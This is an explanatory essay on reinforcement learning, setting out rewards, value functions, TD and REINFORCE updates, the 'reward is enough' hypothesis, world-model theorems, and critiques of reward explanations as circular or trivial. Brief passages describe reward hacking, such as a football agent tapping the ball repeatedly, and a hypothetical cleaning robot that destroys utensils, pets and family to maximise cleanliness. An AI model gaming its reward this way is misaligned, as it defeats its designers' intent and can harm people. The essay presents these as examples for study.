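# Does reward maximisation explain what learning agents can do, and can a learned reward be interpreted?

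## Rewards, policies and what it means to learn a reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. The agent tries something, a number called the reward comes back, and a training procedure adjusts the agent so that behaviour followed by larger rewards becomes more likely. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play board games, control robots and, more recently, write and reason in ordinary language. Its central idea, choosing the behaviour with the highest expected total reward, is older than computers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this is a case of maximising expected utility, the standard account of rational choice in economics.

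Researchers continue to argue over two questions about reward. The first is whether "it maximises reward" explains why an agent trained on reward can play or talk well. The second is whether people can tell what a reward function encodes. A reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each state, action or outcome. It is easy to interpret when it is one line of code, but much harder when it is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers fitted to human judgements. Some critics think the question of interpretation has to come first, because "it maximises reward" explains little until we know what the reward stands for.

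### A corridor with a coin

A corridor of three cells, with a coin in the right-hand one, illustrates the basic terms. At each step the agent moves one cell left or right, except that a wall keeps it in place if it tries to move left from the left-hand cell. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

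The **state** is whatever you need to know about the present situation to predict what an action will lead to. Here it is the agent's cell, and for a language model it is the text so far. Real agents often see less than the full state. For example, a robot in a maze sees the door in front of it, but many places in the maze may have a door that looks the same. The **actions** here are left and right. A **policy** is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. It can be random, such as "toss a coin in every cell".

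The **return** is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, usually with later rewards counted for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In the corridor it is 0.9. One way to read that figure is as a 10 per cent chance, at every step, that the whole business stops before the next one.

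A **value function** gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Under the policy "always go right", the agent steps from the middle cell straight onto the coin, so the middle cell has a value of 1. From the left-hand cell it gets 0 and then 1 a step later, so that cell's value is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. No policy can achieve higher values than these. Under the coin-tossing policy, the values of the same two cells are only about 0.79 and 0.65, because the agent wastes steps. Value therefore depends on the agent's policy, while the reward function is the same under both policies.

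Reward and value can also differ. Every step out of the left-hand cell gives zero reward, yet the cell has a value of 0.9. The rewards collected there don't, on their own, show why an agent might be attracted to it.

The agent's best path depends on the discount, γ. *Reinforcement Learning* works through a very similar example with several values of γ. With γ at 0, only the step onto the goal has any value, so an agent further back has no reason to prefer either direction. With γ at 1, going the wrong way first and turning round later is just as good as going straight there. Only a value in between, such as 0.9, favours the shortest path. The survey concludes that the designer chooses both the discount and the reward function, and that both have to reflect the behaviour the designer wants. So even in the corridor, we can't predict that a reward-maximising agent will walk straight to the coin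 unless we also know the discount.

### How the number changes the agent

So far we have calculated the values using our knowledge of the layout. A learning agent has to estimate them from experience, and there are two basic ways to do this.

Temporal-difference learning keeps an estimate V(s) of the value of each state s and corrects it after every step. If the agent leaves state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the update is

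V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward the agent just received plus the discounted value of its new state, minus the value it had expected. The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves to reduce this error.

Suppose both estimates start at 0, η is 0.5, and the agent moves right from the left-hand cell every time. In the first episode, the step to the middle cell produces an error of 0, so the left-hand estimate stays at 0. The step onto the coin produces an error of 1, so the middle estimate rises to 0.5. In the second episode, the left-hand estimate rises by half of 0.9 × 0.5, to 0.225, and the middle estimate rises to 0.75. After the third, they are 0.45 and 0.875, and with more episodes they approach 0.9 and 1. The left-hand estimate has changed only in response to the middle estimate, which was itself still inaccurate.

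An agent can use a table of state values to choose an action only if it also knows where each action leads. Without that knowledge, it usually stores a value estimate for each pair of state and action instead. In the middle cell, going right is worth 1 and going left is worth 0.81, because the agent would then need two more discounted steps to get back and reach the coin, so it goes right.

The policy gradient skips the table and changes the policy directly. Its simplest version, REINFORCE, runs a whole episode and then adjusts θ, the parameters of the policy (in a neural network, its weights):

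θ ← θ + η Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ Gₖ ∇ log π(aₖ|sₖ)

Here π(aₖ|sₖ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action taken at step k, Gₖ is the return from that step on, and ∇ log π is the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The update makes each action the agent took more likely, in proportion to the return that followed it. A negative return makes the action less likely.

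In the corridor example, suppose one parameter controls the chance of going right from the middle cell. The chance is the logistic function of the parameter, which starts at 0, so the chance starts at 50 per cent, and η is 1. If the agent starts in the middle, steps right and gets the coin, the return is 1, the parameter rises by 0.5, and the chance of going right becomes about 62 per cent. If it goes left first, comes back and then takes the coin, the early step left has a return of 0.81 and lowers the parameter by 0.405. The later step right has a return of 1, but the factor γᵏ⁻¹ reduces its weight to 0.81, so it raises the parameter by 0.405 and cancels the first change. The detour isn't penalised, but the direct route wins over many episodes because it alone produces a net change in the parameter.

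If an episode stops before the agent has found the coin, every return in it is 0 and the update changes nothing. The same is true of temporal-difference learning when all the estimates start at 0. With both rules, the agent can learn only from behaviour it has already produced, at least by accident, and it may take a long time to find the coin by accident when nearly every state gives a reward of 0. Practical versions of the policy gradient often subtract an estimate of the value from the return, so that an action becomes more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse, even if some reward followed. This makes learning steadier but does not help an agent that never reaches the coin.

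### Three things that people call "the reward"

In practice, the word "reward" covers three things, though the corridor seems to have only one. Much of the disagreement about what reward explains comes from switching between these meanings.

One kind of reward function is written by a designer. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) describe Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, the agent who has to learn it. Alice uses a reward function to tell Bob what the task is, but the function may convey it poorly. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a small extra reward for touching the ball. The designer means this as encouragement, but the agent may learn to tap the ball repeatedly and ignore the match. This is reward hacking, which means obtaining high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Anyone can read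 this function and see that it rewards touches, but it doesn't capture what the designer wanted.

Learning a reward function means fitting one to data, often because nobody can write the rule down. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of MineDojo, a project in which agents had to carry out instructions in the video game Minecraft, such as shearing a sheep to get wool. A single frame of the game rarely shows whether the agent has succeeded, so the researchers trained a network, MineCLIP, on a large collection of videos paired with text. The reward was MineCLIP's score for how well the last several frames matched the sentence describing the goal. Other projects fit the function to people's choices between two answers, which gives a reward model, or infer from behaviour a reward that would explain it, which is inverse reinforcement learning.

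Such a function differs from Alice's one-liner, even when both do the same job in training, because nobody decided line by line what MineCLIP should reward. A high score means that the recent frames match the sentence in roughly the way that clips matched text in the collection. We have to test whether a high score also means that the agent has wool.

The last thing to distinguish is whatever the trained agent itself pursues, if it pursues anything. Suppose an agent can see the whole corridor, including the coin, and has trained only with the coin on the right. It walks right every time and collects the full return. It may have learned to go to the coin or to go right, and its training record is consistent with both. If it were placed in the middle cell with the coin on the left, an agent that had learned to go to the coin would walk left, while one that had learned to go right would walk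 away from the coin. The designer's reward function does not determine which behaviour the agent learned, because both earned the same reward in training.

The formalism separates the designer from the agent more sharply than everyday talk does. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines reward as a special observation that the environment sends to the agent, and counts everything outside the decision-making part as environment, including the agent's own body. On that definition, reward comes from outside the agent, regardless of what happens inside it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) makes a related distinction between "subjective goals", where the agent maximising reward also holds the preferences, and "objective goals", where a designer holds the preferences and wants a separate agent to carry them out. Most of today's trained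 systems are of the second kind, so a claim about what the agent wants needs further argument.

### Two hypotheses about reward

Two claims about reward have similar names, and people often confuse them. The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. The reward-is-enough hypothesis, from Silver and colleagues, is that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as helping an agent maximise reward in its environment.

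Sutton claims that any purpose can be captured by some reward function. The 2021 claim is about what happens when an agent pursues such a goal. Silver and colleagues draw this distinction in a footnote, where they say that their subject is the abilities that arise from pursuing any single such goal. They claim that abilities nobody asked for arise because they help the agent maximise some other, simpler reward. This is much stronger than the point, which they set aside, that one can always get a behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, for example by rewarding each grammatical sentence.

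Sutton's hypothesis is easy to confuse with the reward-is-enough hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues note that if one accepts Sutton's hypothesis and the computer scientist John McCarthy's description of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI. This conclusion closely resembles the reward-is-enough hypothesis, but it relies on a definition of intelligence and leaves open which abilities a given reward would produce.

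Sutton's hypothesis is mathematically disputed. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* offers proofs that some natural tasks, including those with several separate objectives and those that call for caution about risk, cannot be captured by the usual kind of reward, a single number that depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues work out the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, without affirming or refuting it. They find that the goal must be a ranking of possible outcomes that obeys five axioms. The two results are less opposed than their titles suggest. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, observe that one of the five axioms already rules out risk-sensitive goals, so at least those counterexamples fall outside the conditions that Bowling and colleagues identify.

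None of this decides the other hypothesis. Even if some cautious goals cannot be expressed by any reward function, maximising a simple reward in a complicated world could still require perception, memory and planning. Conversely, a reward function can express a goal even though the agent that maximises it learns very little. In the corridor, the reward function expresses the goal of getting the coin without any loss, and the agent learns only to step right. This is not a problem for Silver and colleagues, because their argument is about rich environments, in which an agent cannot collect much reward without being good at many things.

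## The case that reward maximisation explains abilities

Silver and three colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published their argument in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. They objected to the usual practice of studying intelligence one ability at a time, with a separate problem and measure of success for each. For perception, the problem might be labelling the objects in a photograph, and for language, working out the grammar of a sentence. For social intelligence, it was often finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player of a game can gain by changing only their own. Silver and colleagues proposed replacing these separate problems with one general goal, maximising reward.

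### The argument, step by step

1. An agent succeeds in an environment to the extent that it accumulates reward there.
2. Some environments, above all the natural world, are so complex that an agent needs a variety of sophisticated abilities to succeed in them.
3. Any behaviour that maximises reward in such an environment must therefore exhibit those abilities.
4. So the pursuit of one goal in one rich environment can produce many abilities, perhaps all of them, without anyone specifying them separately.
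5. Taken to its limit, and applied to all intelligence, this gives the reward-is-enough hypothesis.

The main example is a squirrel whose reward depends only on its hunger, which it acts to keep as low as possible over time. It needs perception to pick out good nuts and motor control to collect them. Because it stores nuts for later, it also needs planning to choose hiding places, memory to find them again, and enough social intelligence to bluff other animals about where the nuts are.

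The other example is a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness, perhaps through occasional inspection by a person. The robot has to tell dirty utensils from clean ones. Less obviously, it would benefit from understanding what people say, which can help it predict the next mess, and from being able to persuade young children to make less mess.

Both examples are thought experiments, and the abilities they describe depend on the setting. A squirrel living where nuts fall all year could keep its hunger low without hiding nuts or remembering where it had put them.

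The argument is also about behaviour that *maximises* reward, while real agents only do better or worse at getting it. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this very well, they suggest, it may have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, or even build a corporation that collects pebbles. But an agent that wandered up and down one beach would also collect plenty of reward, and it would need little more than the ability to see and pick up pebbles. We can't tell from the argument how much reward an agent can get before it needs the more impressive abilities.

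### What one reward would explain

Different rewards in different environments are supposed to lead species to different forms of intelligence, such as echolocation in bats and tool use in chimpanzees. A single reward is also supposed to account for the many abilities of an individual animal.

Silver and colleagues also think that reward explains why an ability exists, which specialised problems leave out. A researcher who treats perception as a labelling problem can describe what an animal does when it tells crocodiles from logs. Reward also explains that the animal needs this ability to avoid being eaten.

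Reward maximisation also has implications for what form an ability should take. Mistaking a crocodile for a log is more dangerous when an animal is swimming than when it is walking, so a reward-maximising animal should be more careful in the water. Turning to check for a predator takes energy and time, so the animal should look only when the benefit justifies the effort. A standard labelling test captures neither behaviour, because it counts every mistake equally and looking takes no effort. Similarly, in social intelligence, a reward-maximiser will take advantage of another player's mistakes rather than follow an equilibrium strategy, which is safe against a player who makes none.

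The last claimed benefit is integration. If perception, memory and planning all develop to maximise a single reward, they already work together. Someone who builds them separately still has to make them do so.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) recounts some critics' objection that a single number is too little to capture human motives. This objection is mainly about how goals are expressed.

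### AlphaZero

The best evidence in the 2021 paper comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Earlier Go researchers had used different techniques for different parts of the game, such as openings, tactics and endgames, and then found it very hard to combine the parts. AlphaZero had a single reward, which was 0 until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

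With that reward it discovered new opening sequences, used surprising shapes that made sense only in view of the whole board, and played safe when it was ahead. It also balanced influence against territory, which nobody had satisfactorily formalised. In chess, the same method led to quite different skills, such as keeping the king safe and the pieces mobile.

AlphaZero learned good openings without being rewarded for them, which is good evidence that a reward can produce abilities it doesn't specify. But the program's designers gave it the rules of each game and a procedure for searching through possible moves, and it could play as many practice games as its computers allowed. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the trained agents they use as examples face far narrower environments than animals do.

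In this argument, an ability is something an observer can recognise in behaviour. Its proponents say that they are not concerned with the internal nature of the agent, and their evidence for AlphaZero's strategic skills comes largely from books about its games.

### Is the environment doing the explaining?

Silver and colleagues set aside the weaker claim that a designer can get any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. That claim could be called circular, because the designer would get only the behaviour the reward already specified.

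They also argue that the choice of reward may not matter much. A squirrel that maximised survival time or minimised pain would still need to see, move about and handle objects, and so would a kitchen robot that maximised praise from its user. They describe the ability to generate intelligence as "often orthogonal" to the goal, meaning many different rewards may lead to similar abilities.

If many different rewards would produce roughly the same abilities, people building an intelligent agent needn't search for one special reward. But this also makes it harder to claim that reward explains the abilities. If we can replace hunger with pain or survival and the squirrel's abilities stay roughly the same, the particular reward can't account for them. Conversely, AlphaZero had the same reward for winning in chess and Go, but developed different abilities because the games were different.

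The formal definition of the environment includes the agent's own body, so a bat's ears and vocal organs are part of its environment. Echolocation surely depends on those organs at least as much as on whatever reward the bat maximises.

Reward still matters, because if it were zero in every state, all policies would be equally good and an agent would have no reason to learn anything, even in the richest environment. The reward also affects which version of an ability is useful. Both the squirrel and the pebble collector need to recognise small round objects, but only the squirrel needs to know which ones are edible.

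A fair reading of the paper is that almost any reward may be enough if the environment is rich and the agent can exploit it. The paper's summary of its key idea is close to this, since it begins with what rich environments require. On this reading, an agent needs perception or memory mostly because of its environment, and the reward explains what it uses them for.

### When an agent must have a model of the world

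The pebble example left open how well an agent must do before it needs a particular ability. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) answer this mathematically for one important ability, predicting what actions will lead to. In *General agents contain world models*, they prove that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model. They use the term to mean an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances of each next state given the current state and the action.

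The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, at least two actions and probabilities that don't change over time, where the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent must see the full state and not choose actions at random. Its goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals ("reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher") or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is the failure rate.

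Anyone who can put goals to the agent and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

for any n greater than 1.

The proof works by making the agent bet. Suppose a robot is on an icy floor, where an attempt to step right works 70 per cent of the time. We give it the goal of making ten attempts and succeeding either at most r times or more than r times, and its first action must commit it to one of these outcomes. If r is 6, the better bet is "more than six", which has probability 0.65. If r is 7, the better bet is "at most seven", which has probability 0.62. A perfect agent will therefore switch bets at r = 7, and dividing 7 by ten gives an estimate of 0.7 for the probability that a step works. Any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would have produced the same switch, but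 goals with more attempts narrow the range.

The bound tightens as the agent becomes more competent. For that 70 per cent transition and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.22 when the agent can manage goals of depth 11, and about 0.07 at depth 101. Even an unreliable agent, which succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, has to be within about 0.2 at depth 101.

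Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

The theorem has several limits:

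- **Short-sighted agents.** If an agent's goals concern only the very next state, its choices may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. Richens and colleagues prove this too.
- **Rare events.** With a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the bound for an event with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.005, five times the probability itself. The agent could be badly wrong about how often it happens.
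- **Use.** The information must be present in the policy, but the agent may not use it to plan.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that sometimes act at random and to agents that see only part of the state, as long as the failure rate is below one half. An agent with a higher failure rate could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin every time, so we could not infer anything about what it knows from its choices.

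However, when the agent can't see the full state, the result still requires goals about the true state. Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals are only about what it observes can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The result might also fail if speed matters, because the proof relies on an agent that makes one clever choice and then acts at random until it has finished. This could seriously limit how the result applies to reinforcement learning, which usually gives later rewards less weight.

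Other recent work questions how closely the theorem's agents resemble real ones. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that theorems of this type assume the agent is told explicitly which task or environment it faces. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent generally can't be competent at everything in a world much bigger than itself, so a real agent needs an accurate model only of the transitions that matter for what it does.

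The theorem doesn't involve reward. It assumes an agent is already competent at many goals and derives a world model from that competence. This supports the move from success to ability in step 3, but the reward-is-enough hypothesis also needs maximising *one* reward to make an agent competent at many goals, and the theorem doesn't show that. The proof needs only a small set of suitable goals, so a single job in a rich environment might include enough of them. Reaching a coin at the right-hand end of a corridor doesn't include enough. An agent that always steps right is optimal there, and its policy contains no information about where a step left would take it.

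### Whether a learner would get there

Silver and colleagues separate the question of what reward-maximising behaviour would look like from the question of how an agent could come to behave that way. On the second question, they conjecture that powerful reinforcement learning agents, placed in complex environments, will in practice develop sophisticated intelligence through trial and error.

"Reward is enough" offers no guarantee of sample efficiency, which is how much an agent can learn from a given amount of experience. The paper says that the speed of learning will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the assumptions built into it, and that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

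It is easy to construct a simple task that is hopeless to learn in practice by trial and error. Suppose a coin is 30 steps to the right of the start, and any step left sends the agent back to the start. The best policy is "go right", but an agent that begins by choosing left or right at random will need about two billion steps, on average, to reach the coin for the first time.

They reply to this kind of worry that an agent can learn from more than the reward, for instance by predicting what it will observe or by watching other agents. They also accept that a good reward-maximiser may need algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. This makes the hypothesis difficult to test by training agents, because when an agent fails to develop an ability, the learning method may be at fault.

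In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton, two of the four researchers who proposed the 2021 conjecture, repeat the claim that even a single reward may be enough to produce broad intelligence if an agent optimises it very effectively. Yet they admit that agents like AlphaZero did not move from simulations with precisely defined rewards to the open-ended problems of the real world. The systems that became good at a wide range of tasks were language models, which learned mainly by imitating human text. This is a real difficulty for the conjecture, and experiments on what reward adds to such models are directly relevant to it.

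Silver and Sutton think imitation will stop producing progress because it can't take a system far beyond what people already know. They point to AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. They expect the next advances to come from agents that learn mostly from their own experience, with "grounded" rewards that measure the actual effects of their actions. A language tutor, for example, could get its reward from the student's exam results. If the reward came instead from an expert judging the lessons in advance, the tutor couldn't discover a better method that the expert failed to appreciate.

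They recognise that an agent with one fixed reward would be hard to direct towards whatever its user wants. Their solution is a neural network that takes in the user's request and signals from the environment, and outputs a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's later feedback would adjust the combination. Many rewards might produce similar abilities, but the choice of reward still strongly affects what the agent does with them. In this design a neural network determines the reward, which makes the reward much harder to inspect than a rule about pebbles.

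Both men have since founded companies based on these ideas. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that Silver's company is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning and raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that invested in Silver's company, says the company aims to build agents that discover new knowledge for themselves. The funding shows that investors take the conjecture seriously, but it isn't evidence that the conjecture is true.

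In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton, who started Oak Lab in July 2026, still calls learning and having a goal central parts of the mind. He and his co-founder Khurram Javed also argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep learning throughout its life.

But Sutton seems less satisfied with the available methods than he was in 2025. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* said that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes him as calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". If he is right, today's agents aren't a fair test of the 2021 conjecture.

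## The objection that a reward explains nothing until it is interpreted

Even if an agent acquired every ability it needed by maximising a single reward, some critics would deny that the reward explained those abilities. One objection is that the explanation is circular, because people infer the reward from the behaviour and then use it to explain the same behaviour. Another is that the explanation is trivial, because everything maximises some reward. A third is that a reward is only a number, and explains nothing until someone says what it means.

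### Circularity

By 1950, psychologists were arguing about whether Edward Thorndike's law of effect was circular. The law holds that an animal tends to repeat actions that lead to a satisfying state of affairs, which Thorndike defined as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to bring about. Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, quotes the psychologist Leo Postman on how a critic might reword the law: "The animal does what it does because it does it". Postman thought this rewording was a little unfair but that the danger of circularity was real.

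The best-known version of the charge comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner had tried to explain human speech by reinforcement, which happens when an event makes the behaviour just before it more likely in future. Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, accepted this idea in Skinner's laboratory, where a rat pressed a bar and got a pellet that anyone could see. But he objected that when Skinner explained speech, he identified reinforcers wherever his explanation needed them. A writer could be reinforced by readers centuries later, and a person by "hearing" their own name when nobody had spoken it. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had become another way to say that X wants or likes Y.

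Skinner treated the causes of speech in the same way. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner would attribute the response to some subtle property of the painting. If the person had instead said that it was hanging too low or clashed with the wallpaper, Skinner would have named a different property. As Chomsky put it, "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response."

Roitblat (2021), in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, raises a similar objection to the reward-is-enough hypothesis. On his reading, Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure that success by reward, and then use reward maximisation to explain intelligence. He compares this to a joke in Molière, where a would-be doctor says opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

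Roitblat is right about a sentence like "intelligent agents succeed because they maximise reward". His argument is weaker against claims about particular abilities. We can find out whether a squirrel remembers where it buried a nut without knowing anything about its reward. So it isn't true by definition that a squirrel needs memory to keep its hunger low, and in the earlier example, where nuts fall all year, it doesn't need it.

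Silver and colleagues say their view differs from behaviourism because a reinforcement learning agent can build and use an internal state. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that even radical behaviourists accepted internal states but gave them a minor role. Even if this difference is real, it doesn't answer Chomsky's objection that Skinner chose the reinforcers after hearing the speech. A theorist can do that no matter how much goes on inside the agent.

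Glukhov also compares reward maximisation with *Homo economicus*, the economist's model of a person who always pursues wealth. A typical innovator can expect little or no financial gain, and a typical criminal would probably earn more over a lifetime by doing something legal. An economist can defend the model by adding a sense of "calling" to the innovator's reward, but then has to explain why so few people feel called.

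If Glukhov is right about criminals' earnings, then the claim that people maximise their income is false, so it can't also be empty. It becomes empty when the economist adds whatever reward would make it true. The reward in Glukhov's kitchen robot example also has content. He complains that the robot might maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family, but he couldn't have predicted this from the reward alone if the reward were empty.

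Meehl had explained how to avoid this circularity nine years before Chomsky's review. He imagined a Martian scientist who knows nothing about pleasure or hunger, watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after many runs it nearly always turns right. When it turns right, it twists its body to the right and ends up in a box with knots in the wood, in front of a cup of sunflower seeds, and nearer to a green wall, a dynamo across the campus and the North Pole. The Martian changes these consequences one at a time and finds that only the seeds affect which way the rat turns, and that they have much less effect if the rat has just eaten.

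So far the Martian knows only a fact about one maze. But seeds also strengthen lever-pressing, chain-pulling and marble-rolling in hungry rats. Meehl defined a reinforcer as a stimulus that strengthens at least one response the animal is able to learn. His Weak Law of Effect states that every reinforcer will strengthen *any* response the animal is able to learn. This doesn't follow from the definition, and an experiment could refute it by finding something that strengthens one learnable response but not another. Meehl knew of awkward cases, such as a very hungry cat that has to carry fresh liver across a room and put it in a box. He thought psychologists could usually point to a stronger competing response, which in the cat's case is presumably eating the liver.

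Once we know that seeds are reinforcing, we can use that fact to explain why a rat has learned something new. Meehl compared this to saying that a door keeps closing because it has a spring on the other side, which isn't a deep explanation but isn't circular either.

I find this a convincing defence of the rat experiments, but it doesn't help *Verbal Behavior*.

 Nobody had identified the writer's reinforcer in one setting and then tried it in another.

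Meehl also stated a riskier Strong Law, that animals learn *only* through reinforcers of this general kind. Chomsky cites an experiment by Blodgett that seems to contradict it. Rats explored a maze with no reward, and when food appeared they made far fewer errors than rats that hadn't explored. Some theorists replied that exploring had satisfied an exploratory drive. If the learning is the only evidence for the drive, this reply has the same problem as the economist's "calling". But there could be other evidence. Monkeys will keep solving problems when the only reward is 30 seconds of looking out of a window, and an experimenter could check whether the view also strengthens other behaviour.

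Such a check is often impossible because no one recorded the supposed rewards. Dennett (1978), in *Brainstorms*, imagines being robbed for the first time and handing over his wallet. A strict Skinnerian has to assume that Dennett was once rewarded for doing something similar in a similar situation, but cannot say what that situation was or how it was similar. Dennett, too, compares this explanation to Molière's dormitive virtue.

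### Triviality

The second complaint has a short proof. Take any deterministic policy π, however foolish, in a task that never ends, and define the reward for taking action a in state s as

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

No step pays more than 1, so with a discount γ below 1, no policy can have a return above

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

An agent that follows π from any state gets the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so π is optimal. With γ at 0.9, the maximum return is 10, and an agent that departs from π at step k, counting from 0, loses 0.9ᵏ.

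If the task can end, the reward needs a small change, because an agent might get more reward by delaying the end. Suppose we try to make "always go right" optimal in the three-cell corridor by giving a reward of 1 for every step right. From the middle cell, stepping right onto the coin ends the episode with a return of 1. But an agent that moves back and forth between the middle and left cells forever gets 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.7. Giving a reward of 0 for following π and −1 for departing from it fixes this, because following π then gives a return of 0 and no policy can do better.

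A reward of zero at every step makes every policy optimal, including random ones, because they all have a return of zero. Any other constant reward has the same effect if the task never ends.

The claim that an agent maximises some reward therefore rules out no behaviour. It is true of AlphaZero, of a chess program that resigns on the first move, and of a stone, if we count staying put as its policy. The proof covers one policy at a time, and Abel and colleagues showed that a reward of the usual kind can't capture some *sets* of acceptable policies. But to explain what a particular agent does, we need a reward for only one policy.

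Silver and colleagues set aside this weaker claim because their hypothesis concerns abilities that nobody rewarded directly. To write down the reward in the proof, we have to list what the agent does in every state, so the reward only restates the behaviour.

A longer corridor shows how allowing only simple rewards makes the claim that an agent maximises reward more informative. With 30 cells and two actions in each, there are 2³⁰ deterministic policies, or just over a billion. If any reward is allowed, every policy is optimal for some reward. If the reward must instead be a single coin in one of the cells, reaching it ends the episode, and γ is 0.9, the best policy is to walk towards the coin from either side. Only 31 of the billion policies do this for some position of the coin, so saying that an agent maximises a reward of this kind rules out nearly all of them.

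### What a reward of 7 means

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, ask what a reward of 7 means. They borrow the distinction in linguistics between syntax, how expressions fit together, and semantics, what they mean. On their account, rewards are the basic symbols, and we combine them into values by adding over time and averaging over what might happen. Both rewards and values refer to a preference ordering over policies.

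The meaning of a reward depends on more than its number. If the coin in the three-cell corridor gives a reward of 7 instead of 1, the values of the two other cells rise to 7 and 6.3, but the best policy is still to go right. An agent would prefer a reward of 7 to an alternative of 1, but not to an alternative of 9. The meaning of a value also depends on more than its number because, in standard utility theory, we can multiply all the utilities by a positive number, or add a constant to them, without changing the preferences they represent.

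Two different reward functions can therefore mean the same thing, as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" do. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also aims to beat the previous day's time. If the runner earns extra reward for getting faster but loses none for getting slower, the best policy is to slow down and speed up again forever. If getting slower loses a corresponding amount of reward, the extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. This second scheme is called potential shaping, and Abel and Ho treat it as a change of syntax that preserves meaning.

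Under their account, we can tell when two rewards mean the same thing, but not what either is about. A table with three states, two actions and a reward of 1 for reaching the last state could describe our corridor or a lift that should go to the top floor. The preference ordering over policies is the same in both cases, so we have to know what the states stand for to find out whether the reward is for a coin or for the top floor.

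This seems to start a regress, in which each set of symbols needs another to interpret it, but it can stop in at least two places. Abel and Ho leave open whether a theory of goals should begin with the representation or with its meaning.

The regress can stop with a person. Alice, the designer who uses a reward to tell Bob what to do, knows what she wants, and we can ask her. The regress also stops if we infer the preferences from the agent's own behaviour, but then we are again reasoning in a circle, because we explain the behaviour by preferences we inferred from it.

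An explanation can also stop at physical causes, because a training procedure doesn't have to interpret the reward. In the REINFORCE example, a coin worth 1 raised the agent's chance of going right from 50 to about 62 per cent. A coin worth 7 would have raised it to about 97 per cent, because REINFORCE multiplies the update by the return. The two rewards mean the same thing on Abel and Ho's account, but they affect the learner differently. We can explain this difference with arithmetic without saying what 7 means.

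Dennett's defence of the law of effect relies on this kind of mechanical explanation. He argues that psychologists have to explain intelligence without assuming it, for instance without positing an intelligent agent inside the brain. The law of effect meets this requirement because it describes a process in which nothing needs to understand what a reward stands for. An animal's responses vary more or less arbitrarily, and reinforcers make some of them more likely, much as natural selection favours some organisms over others. Natural selection also explains why food is a reinforcer, since animals with unhelpful reinforcers tended not to survive.

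Dennett extends the law to thinking. Some animals have what he calls an inner environment, which selects among possible actions before the animal tries them. In Karl Popper's phrase, this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Natural selection or earlier learning could have produced the inner environment, so it doesn't need an interpreter either.

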